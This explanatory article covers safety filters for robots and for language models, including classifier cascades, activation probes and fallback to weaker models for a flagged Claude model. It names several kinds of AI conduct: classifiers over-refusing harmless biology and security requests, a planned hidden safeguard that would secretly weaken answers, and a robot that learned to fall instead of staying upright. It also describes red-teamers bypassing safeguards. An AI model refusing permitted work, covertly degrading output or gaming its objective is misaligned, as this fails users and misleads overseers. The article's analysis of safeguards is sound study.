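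S2C's robots still broke a safety rule in 10% to 12% of games, so the filter was imperfect and the theorem doesn't directly apply. The paper leaves open what can be guaranteed with an imperfect filter. Against a human opponent, a real robot trained with S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 trials as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The best competing method, which had no filter in these trials, succeeded in 5 as attacker and 6 as defender, so S2C led by only one or two trials.

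Adding a safety filter after training does less harm when the controller seldom needs correcting. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a learned filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. The filter let a well-trained controller work without unnecessary overrides and made a badly trained one safer.

### Training the filter and the controller together

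Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the filter and the controller at the same time. One network learns to predict $Q(s,a)$, the worst harm ahead if the robot takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as it can. A positive value means a violation. The filter is a second network, trained to minimise

$$\lVert a_{\text{executed}} - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{Q(s, a_{\text{executed}}) + \delta,\ 0\}$$

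The first term keeps corrections small. The second penalises actions predicted to be unsafe, with a safety margin $\delta$ and a weight $\lambda$ that grows during training. If every action looks unsafe, the second term still pushes the filter toward the least harmful one. This covers a case the theorem excludes, where the robot can no longer avoid failure.

The controller trains with the filter on, and its reward does not penalize the filter's corrections. Because the theorem assumes a fixed filter, Zhang and colleagues keep the filter fixed during each controller update but let it change between updates.

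FAITH was tested on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, 80.37% of 4,096 trials were safe. With FAITH, 99.95% were safe, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered controller's task score. A simpler, hand-designed filter came close, with 99.71% safe trials (12 unsafe trials, compared with FAITH's 2) and nearly the same task score.

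In a harder test, a push at the start could make the robot fall into the protected area. FAITH kept 85.45% of trials safe, compared with 84.52% for the best version of the hand-designed filter, but its task score was 31% lower. The robot had learned to fall away from the protected area, which did not count as unsafe, instead of trying to stay upright. Zhang and colleagues also tried FAITH on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it was safe.

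In further tests on a simulated car, training the controller without the filter lowered its average task score from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe trials from 100% to 98.4%. A new controller trained with FAITH's finished filter scored 18.46 with no violations. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the controller with the filter on, and it made little difference whether the filter was still learning.

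Joint training also gives the filter fewer examples of danger over time, because the robot gets into fewer dangerous situations as the controller and filter improve. FAITH keeps old examples and sometimes lets a backup controller take over to collect more. Without the backup controller's data, the share of safe trials in a simple braking task fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between runs.

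Some methods calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. If a filter limits speed to 0.5, for example, raising the proposed speed from 0.7 to 0.8 has no effect, and the controller needs that information to learn well. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) replaced the correct calculation with one that treats the filter as if it changed nothing. The success rate in an environment very different from the training one fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

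### Replacing the filter

FAITH's trained filter worked with a new controller. There is less evidence about the reverse case, where a trained controller gets a new filter, although that is closer to what happens when the owner of a classifier retrains it. Zhang and colleagues kept the car's controller and its harm predictor but replaced the filter network with a search over 1,025 randomly sampled actions. The share of safe trials fell from 100% to 96.9%, and the task score fell slightly. The search may be a worse filter, so these drops don't show that the controller had adapted too closely to the original filter.

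Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also changed their filter after training. During training, it kept only the next action close to the controller's proposal, but in use it kept the next two close. The change reduced chattering for every controller they tested, so at least some changes to a filter are harmless. Neither experiment replaced a learned filter with one that makes different mistakes about which actions are safe.

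### Filters that measure their own uncertainty

A learned filter is most likely to miss dangers that were absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an example in which the filter uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions from camera images. The training data did not show a car entering one dangerous area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would be back in a safe spot.

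The UNISafe method trains several networks to make the same prediction and treats strong disagreement between them as a danger. The filter then steers away from both known failures and situations it can't predict. To set the threshold, the researchers measured disagreement on familiar trajectories kept out of training and chose a value that such trajectories would seldom exceed. This limits false positives in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar dangers.

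In a simulated driving task, the filter caught 95% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones at the chosen threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut wrong flags to 2%, but the filter then caught only 43% of unsafe states. With the threshold lowered by 0.3, the filter caught 96% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones.

Seo and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials with no filter, 30% with a learned filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. But the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%, and the share of actions the filter replaced rose from 7% to 38%. The arm's controller had trained without the filter. Training it with the filter on might leave fewer trials unfinished, but the researchers did not test this.

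In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a controller and an uncertainty-aware safety filter together. As the robot collects data, the filter's predictions improve and it permits more actions. On two simulated tasks, the robot failed about a hundredth as often as it did with established safe-training methods.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises UNISafe for keeping robots out of unfamiliar places that may be safe. Its own method adjusts the filter's threshold while the robot is running, based on how wrong recent predictions were. A controller trained with a fixed threshold would then run under a filter whose strictness keeps changing, and the theorem does not cover that case.

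Faulty sensors are harder to guard against. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail at the same time as the controller if both use the same corrupted camera images, and recommends giving them partly independent information. In S2C, the filter and the controller receive the same measurements, so a wrong position reading could lead the controller to propose a dangerous action and the filter to permit it.

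## Passing flagged exchanges to a second classifier

A chat system often has time for a second check before it refuses, unlike a robot, whose safety filter has to act within a fraction of a second. In a *cascade*, a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The second classifier clears most of the first one's false positives, so they add a little computation but the user never notices them.

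Anthropic adopted this design for the classifiers that stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read Claude's answer as it appeared. Either classifier could stop an exchange by itself, so a false positive from either one was enough to stop a harmless exchange.

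An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A later version had a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model with no classifiers and used an estimated 23.7% more compute.

### Why the first stage can be strict

Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and $r_2$ the share of those that the second stage flags. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the matching shares for harmless exchanges. The cascade's overall recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ are

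$$R = r_1 r_2, \qquad F = f_1 f_2$$

The second stage receives only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage misses. If first-stage recall $r_1$ is 90%, overall recall is 90% even with a perfect second stage.

Take the first section's example of 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, with a loss of 100 for each miss and 1 for each wrong refusal. Suppose a second classifier re-examines whatever the first one flags at either of the two thresholds compared there, with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on the items it sees. Leaving out computing costs, the results are:

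| Design | Misses | Wrong refusals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold alone | 2 | 198 | 398 |
| Stricter threshold alone | 0.5 | 792 | 842 |
| Original threshold, then second classifier | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Stricter threshold, then second classifier | 2.5 | 16 | 265 |

Adding a second classifier without changing the first one's threshold gains nothing here, because the extra misses cancel out the reduction in wrong refusals. Making the first classifier stricter at the same time does produce a gain. The second classifier then examines about 890 items and clears 776 of the 792 harmless ones.

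The same reasoning gives a cut-off for a single item. If a second look costs $c$, escalating an item is better than passing it when its probability of harm $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{f_2\,C_{\text{flag}} + c}{r_2\,C_{\text{miss}} + f_2\,C_{\text{flag}}}$$

With $c = 0.001$, the cut-off is about 0.02%, compared with 1% when every flag led to a refusal.

Adding stages reduces recall further. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives the example of ten stages that each have 95% recall and a 52% false-positive rate. The whole cascade wrongly flags only about 0.14% of harmless items, but its recall is about 60%.

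### Replacing the first stage with a probe

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt Anthropic's system in three steps. First, they replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt because an answer can look harmless on its own. This classifier needed 50% more computation than the two it replaced.

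The next design put a smaller classifier in front of a newly trained exchange classifier. The smaller one used about a third as much compute and escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes roughly $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

To reduce the compute used by the first stage, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's internal activations. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a logit of 0 means even odds.

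The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

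Training the probe involves a label-noise problem like the one in token filtering. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph, the label is wrong for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues average the logit over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and then weight the loss at each position $t$ by

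$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged logit. In an exchange with just two positions, scored -4 and 2, the first would get about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, even when the exchange later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, the largest weight goes to whichever position looks most harmful, so training strongly discourages confident false positives.

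### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe runs throughout Claude's answer and escalates the exchange when its score passes a threshold. An exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then examines it. The decision depends on a weighted sum of the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when this sum is above 0. A student asks about a laboratory technique, and the probe gives a logit of 1 (a 73% chance of harm) while the classifier gives -4 (2%). The sum is -1.25, so Claude answers. If the logits were 3 and -1, the sum would be 1.2 and the system would refuse, although the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange.

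A high probe score can thus make up for a miss by the second classifier, but it can also preserve one of the probe's false positives. The recall formula still applies if $r_2$ is the recall of the combined score on escalated exchanges.

### Refusals and computing costs

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. They used a *shadow deployment*, which normally means a new system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

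If "traffic" and "queries" are measured in the same units, a million queries would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalations would end in refusal. Refusing everything the probe flagged would produce 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be below 0.05%.

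Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the first system's 0.38 percentage points and reports an 87% drop, but these figures are hard to compare. The 0.38 points are an *increase* over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. A conversation can also contain several queries, each of which could be refused. However, the first system's figure covers only chemical weapons. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, Sharma and colleagues put the false-positive rate at about 1.74%.

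Cunningham and colleagues also give refusal rates on live traffic for their own version of the first system and for each later design:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% |

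By this measure, refusals fell by about a third from the first system to the last. The largest drop came with the exchange classifier, which preceded the cascade. Adding the small first-stage classifier hardly changed the refusal rate, even though it flagged about 10% of traffic. The version with the probe refused slightly more. These rates come from different periods and models, so small differences may not mean much. The cascade's main benefit was to greatly reduce the compute needed for screening without passing the first stage's many false positives on to users.

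Only part of the saving came from the cascade. The first cascade cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but a newer exchange classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. Anthropic's headline reduction in added computing cost, from 23.7% to about 1%, also compares classifiers guarding different models. The 23.7% is an estimate from token prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% assumes traffic on Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model, so the cost of any classifier is a smaller percentage of the total. The table's drop from 100 to 3.5 is a fairer comparison.

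Scientists can also face a higher refusal rate than the average over all traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The rate also depends on how strict Anthropic makes the filter for each model. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a flag on Claude Fable 5 and was sent to a less capable model. The same question later got a normal response.

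### When both stages make the same mistakes

The example used a 2% false positive rate for the second classifier, even on harmless items that the first stage had escalated. In practice, classifiers often misclassify the same items. At a 2% rate, the second classifier would wrongly flag 198 of the full stream's 9,900 harmless items. If all 198 were among the 792 harmless items that the first stage escalated, the cascade would wrongly refuse 198 items instead of 16, as many as the second classifier would have refused by itself.

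*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models for authorised break-in tests, warns that two classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs when they come from the same model family and differ only in their prompts. The second classifier then adds little but delay.

When the two stages miss harmful exchanges, it is better that they miss the same ones. If the first stage misses only exchanges that the second would also have missed, it does not lower overall recall. Ideally, the two stages would agree about harmful exchanges but wrongly flag different harmless ones.

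Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who test safeguards by trying to get past them. The Haiku-based classifier's ranking of these exchanges was closer to the smaller classifier's than to the probe's. When every system was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together stopped more harmful answers than either did alone. Combining the smaller classifier with the Haiku-based one helped only modestly.

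The probe was trained on the same data as the separate classifiers, so it probably makes different errors because it reads Claude's activations instead of the text alone. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

These exchanges were all attempts to get harmful answers. The results are good evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attempts, but they don't show whether the two wrongly flag different harmless questions. The low share of escalations that ended in refusal is better evidence on that point, though a more accurate second stage could also explain it.

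Google DeepMind tested a similar combination on requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that decides cases scoring above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and sends only those in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade had a lower weighted error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

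Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model made the results worse, perhaps because it overruled the probe where the probe was right. On harmless security questions that resembled attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% and the probe 7%. The design also never sends the probe's most confident false positives to the language model, a weakness that Anthropic's design does not have.

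### What the first stage lets through

Anthropic's probe keeps scoring an exchange while Claude writes, so an answer that looks harmless at first can still trigger an escalation later. But if the score stays below the threshold until the end, the second classifier never runs. The probe's recall on real harmful traffic is unknown, since measuring it would require finding the harmful exchanges the probe missed.

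Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. The earlier cascade had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, red-teamers would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the final system is safer. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the earlier cascade that worked across the questions.

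Checking some "safe" verdicts as well can recover first-stage misses. *Regime-Conditional Verification* trains separate probes to estimate how likely a classifier's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are to be wrong. The probes use the classifier's internal representation as input, so they can draw on information that the verdict doesn't reflect but can't supply anything the classifier didn't capture.

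Anthropic has since added a check that runs whether or not the first stage flags anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Harmful conversations that the stronger classifier also missed don't count against these figures.

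A 1% false-positive rate would be high if each flag caused a refusal, but these flags lead to further investigation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system does not block anything itself. It can therefore reveal a miss only after the user has received the answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

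These error rates exclude traffic that bypasses the classifiers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

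## Answering flagged requests with a less capable model

When its classifiers flag a request, a system can send the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This is called a *fallback*. A harmless user still gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one, and a malicious user gets only as much help as the weaker model can give.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this design on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). At launch, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered flagged requests.

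### In the app and through the API

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's apps automatically re-run a flagged request on an Opus model unless the user has turned switching off. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

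Text the user didn't write can trigger a flag. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, content from connected services and Claude's memory. Someone who asks for a summary of several files could lose Fable for the rest of the conversation because one file is a virology paper. Rewording the request wouldn't help while the paper was still in the conversation.

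Developers who use Fable through its API have to request fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if they don't, a flagged request produces a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Developers can accept Anthropic's recommended fallback for each category or list up to three models to try in order. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that the setting covers only one request. A retry button that builds its own request may omit the setting, and the user then gets a refusal. In a program that runs several agents, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus.

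A classifier can also interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. If the program shows the answer as it is written, Opus continues from the text already on the screen, but it doesn't receive Fable's reasoning. For about an hour afterwards, the API normally sends requests in that conversation straight to Opus, to avoid paying for a likely refusal at every turn. If Opus is overloaded when a flag occurs, the user gets the refusal.

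Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the subject of the request. The table shows where flagged requests go from Fable and from two later Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the Opus models.

| Subject of the flag | Fable | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
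| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 at launch, now no recommended fallback in the API | Refusal | Refusal |

The fallback model only has to be weaker in the flagged subject. Opus 5 receives Fable's flagged biology requests because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable at long biology research tasks, but Opus 5's own flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's. The newest version of Fable still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

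Anthropic's guidance on attempts to extract Fable's reasoning is inconsistent. The app's help page says these requests may fall back to another model, while the developer guide recommends changing the prompt instead of retrying on a different model.

### Flagging harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers' threshold low, so they flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless and pass only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this band of flagged harmless requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

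Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of use:

| Kind of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
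| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some wrong flags |

The safety margin includes much of the third row and a little of the fourth. It catches more harmful requests and limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak that fools the classifier only slightly.

Suppose every truly dangerous request scores at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker can lower any request's score by 0.3 by rewording it. If the threshold is 0.7, a dangerous request that scored 0.9 now scores 0.6 and passes. If the threshold is 0.4, every truly dangerous request is still flagged, because it scores at least 0.5 after rewording. The threshold rule in the first section leaves out this benefit of a lower threshold because it treats scores as fixed. A jailbreak that lowered scores by more than 0.4 could still get dangerous requests past the lower threshold.

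The second row of the table is a different problem, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request. They differ in whether the owner of the target system has agreed. The text doesn't show that, so a better text classifier couldn't separate the two. Anthropic instead checks who is asking, through verification programmes that give approved security and life-science professionals looser safeguards.

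### What a wrong flag still costs

Suppose a harmless user loses 1 unit of value from a refusal, and the fallback's answer is worth a share $q$ of Fable's. The user then loses $1-q$ from a wrong flag. The value of $q$ should be close to 1 for a simple question, but it is lower for the difficult work that would lead someone to choose Fable.

Scores in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* give a rough range for $q$. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and Opus 5 scored 56.6%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. If value is proportional to these scores, $q$ is about 0.93 for the exam and 0.55 for the research tasks. A wrong flag would then reduce the value by 0.07 for the exam and 0.45 for the research tasks. Neither test consists of flagged requests,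 so the true values could be quite different.

Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse the request too. In that case the harmless user loses the full unit.

A wrong flag can also cost the user money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that its classifiers stopped before Fable had written anything. It now charges for such refusals when the flag concerns biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction, to make large-scale attacks on the safeguards more expensive. A wrongly flagged biologist with fallback switched on therefore pays for both the refusal and Opus's answer, although Anthropic credits the cost of loading the conversation into the new model.

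Anthropic justifies these charges by citing the low number of false positives it measures in those categories. But its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. When the classifier stops a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, Anthropic can count the flag as correct even though the researcher meant no harm.

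Fallback also makes a *correct* flag less effective, because the malicious user gets an answer from Opus. Let $h$ be the harm that answer does. Flagging a harmful request then prevents a loss of only $C_{\text{miss}} - h$, and the cut-off for flagging becomes

$$p > \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + C_{\text{miss}} - h}$$

With the first section's costs of 0.1 for a wrong flag and 100 for a miss, the cut-off stays at about 0.1% if Opus's answer is harmless and rises to 0.2% if it does half as much harm as Fable's. So a strict classifier still makes sense even with a fairly capable fallback. But if Opus's answer did 99% as much harm, the cut-off would rise to about 9%, because flagging would prevent only 1% of the harm. The fallback has to be useful to harmless users and much less useful to attackers, which is hardest when both want the same information.

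### How often the classifiers trigger

Three small percentages are cited for Fable's safeguards, and each measures something different. According to the launch announcement, the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, and a session with ten flags counts the same as a session with one.

The figure of 0.05% of *queries* comes from Cunningham and colleagues, cited in the previous section, and covers an earlier model and classifiers aimed at a narrower range of content. The third figure, about 0.03% of traffic, was Anthropic's estimate for the safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models alone.

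The session and query figures are hard to compare without knowing how many requests a session contains. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean flags on about 0.26% of requests, and a 0.05% query rate would mean flags in about 1% of sessions. Real flags are not independent, since a user who has one biology question flagged will probably have others flagged too.

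For the same reason, an average over all users is a poor guide to how often people in a particular profession are flagged. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards by using standard cancer terminology. Such cases are consistent with the 5% figure, because a classifier could flag nearly every biologist and still affect fewer than 5% of all sessions.

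### Hidden safeguards and the first complaints

The loudest complaints at launch were about a safeguard that had Fable give worse answers itself instead of falling back to a less capable model. The original system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, applied this safeguard to requests for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers without telling the user, by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or applying a light fine-tune.

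Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what someone asks or make clear that it won't. Others objected that researchers would no longer know what they were measuring. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, one day after the launch. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records that the safeguard now switches visibly to an Opus model. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

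Wrong flags do less harm when users can see them. Users who know about a flag can reword the request, try another company's model or report the mistake. Otherwise, they may accept a poor answer as the best Fable can do, and Anthropic never hears about the error. The advantage of hiding a flag is that attackers can't easily tell which wording got past the classifier.

### The suspension and the July classifier

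On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin.

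Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So by Anthropic's account, a bypass that exposed nothing dangerous led to more wrong flags for programmers. A safety margin is supposed to make small breaches tolerable, but that only works if governments and the public accept them. If they treat every breach as a failure, the developer has a reason to keep widening the margin.

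### The August revision and its limits

Anthropic gives two main reasons why it blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. First, Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful and beneficial requests can be hard to tell apart from their text. For instance, researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Second, Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology.

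In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one retrained on examples generated from rewritten rules, which describe harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable can now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students with biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

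Cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, should see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing, exploits or vulnerability scans of compiled programs still go to Opus.

These percentages don't show how much more accurate the classifiers became. Part of the 60% comes from a rule change that now permits searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also describes the 85% first as a drop in all biology-related fallbacks and later as a drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give miss rates for the old and new classifiers. Without them, outsiders can't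 tell whether the launch classifier's extra flags caught anything that the new one lets through.

The changes also help some users far more than others. A patient with a question about a blood test regains nearly all the help they had lost, but a drug designer has to use Opus or apply for verified access. The benchmark scores above suggest that Opus is much worse than Fable at the long research tasks a drug designer needs.

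### Scores that mix two models

Fallback makes test results harder to interpret, because a score under Fable's name may include answers from Opus. Suppose Fable solves 80% of the tasks in a test and Opus solves 50%. The classifiers flag 10% of the tasks, and the flagged tasks are as hard as the rest. Fable then scores 80% without safeguards, $0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 50 = 77\%$ with fallback, and 72% if flagged tasks are refused and counted as failures.

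Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an idea of the real effect. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was 0.7 points, less than the statistical error that Anthropic reported for that test with earlier models.

Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 also uses two scoring rules. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Flagged tasks counted as zero for Fable 5, but an Opus model completed them for Fable 5.1, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in scoring.

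Long tasks are especially likely to mix models. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, almost 10% of tasks with 100 requests will contain at least one flagged request. Opus may then carry out all the remaining steps, so the result combines work from both models.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has adapted Inspect, its tool for running evaluations, to track refusals and fallback answers. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused task typically scores zero without fallback and looks the same as a real failure. Evaluators can make Inspect raise an error at each refusal, or turn on fallback and have it record which model produced each answer. Inspect supports fallback only through Anthropic's own API, so the same evaluation could contain fallback answers from Opus when run there and refusals when run through another company's cloud service.

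Ordinary users face a similar problem when they compare versions. Geeky Gadgets' *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark after its July return than it had in June. The article adds that Opus may have produced some of the answers, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Fable itself got worse.

The right score depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model should test with fallback on, because that is what its staff will use. A researcher measuring the model's own abilities needs the safeguards off. Someone assessing what an attacker could do with the public product should also keep fallback on. In Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable makes no progress on offensive cyber tasks, but Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocks flagged requests. With fallback, Fable performs about as well as Opus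 4.8, according to the system card.

### Models not trained for the job

A fallback model mostly receives requests about a few sensitive subjects, and many of these are harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Sometimes it has to finish an answer that a more capable model began, without seeing that model's reasoning.

Anthropic's announcements and guides do not mention training any Opus model for this role. They present Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as general-purpose models that happen to be less capable in the flagged subjects. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. That could reduce the harm from requests that reach Opus 5, but it would not teach the model to better answer harmless users whose requests a stricter classifier has flagged.

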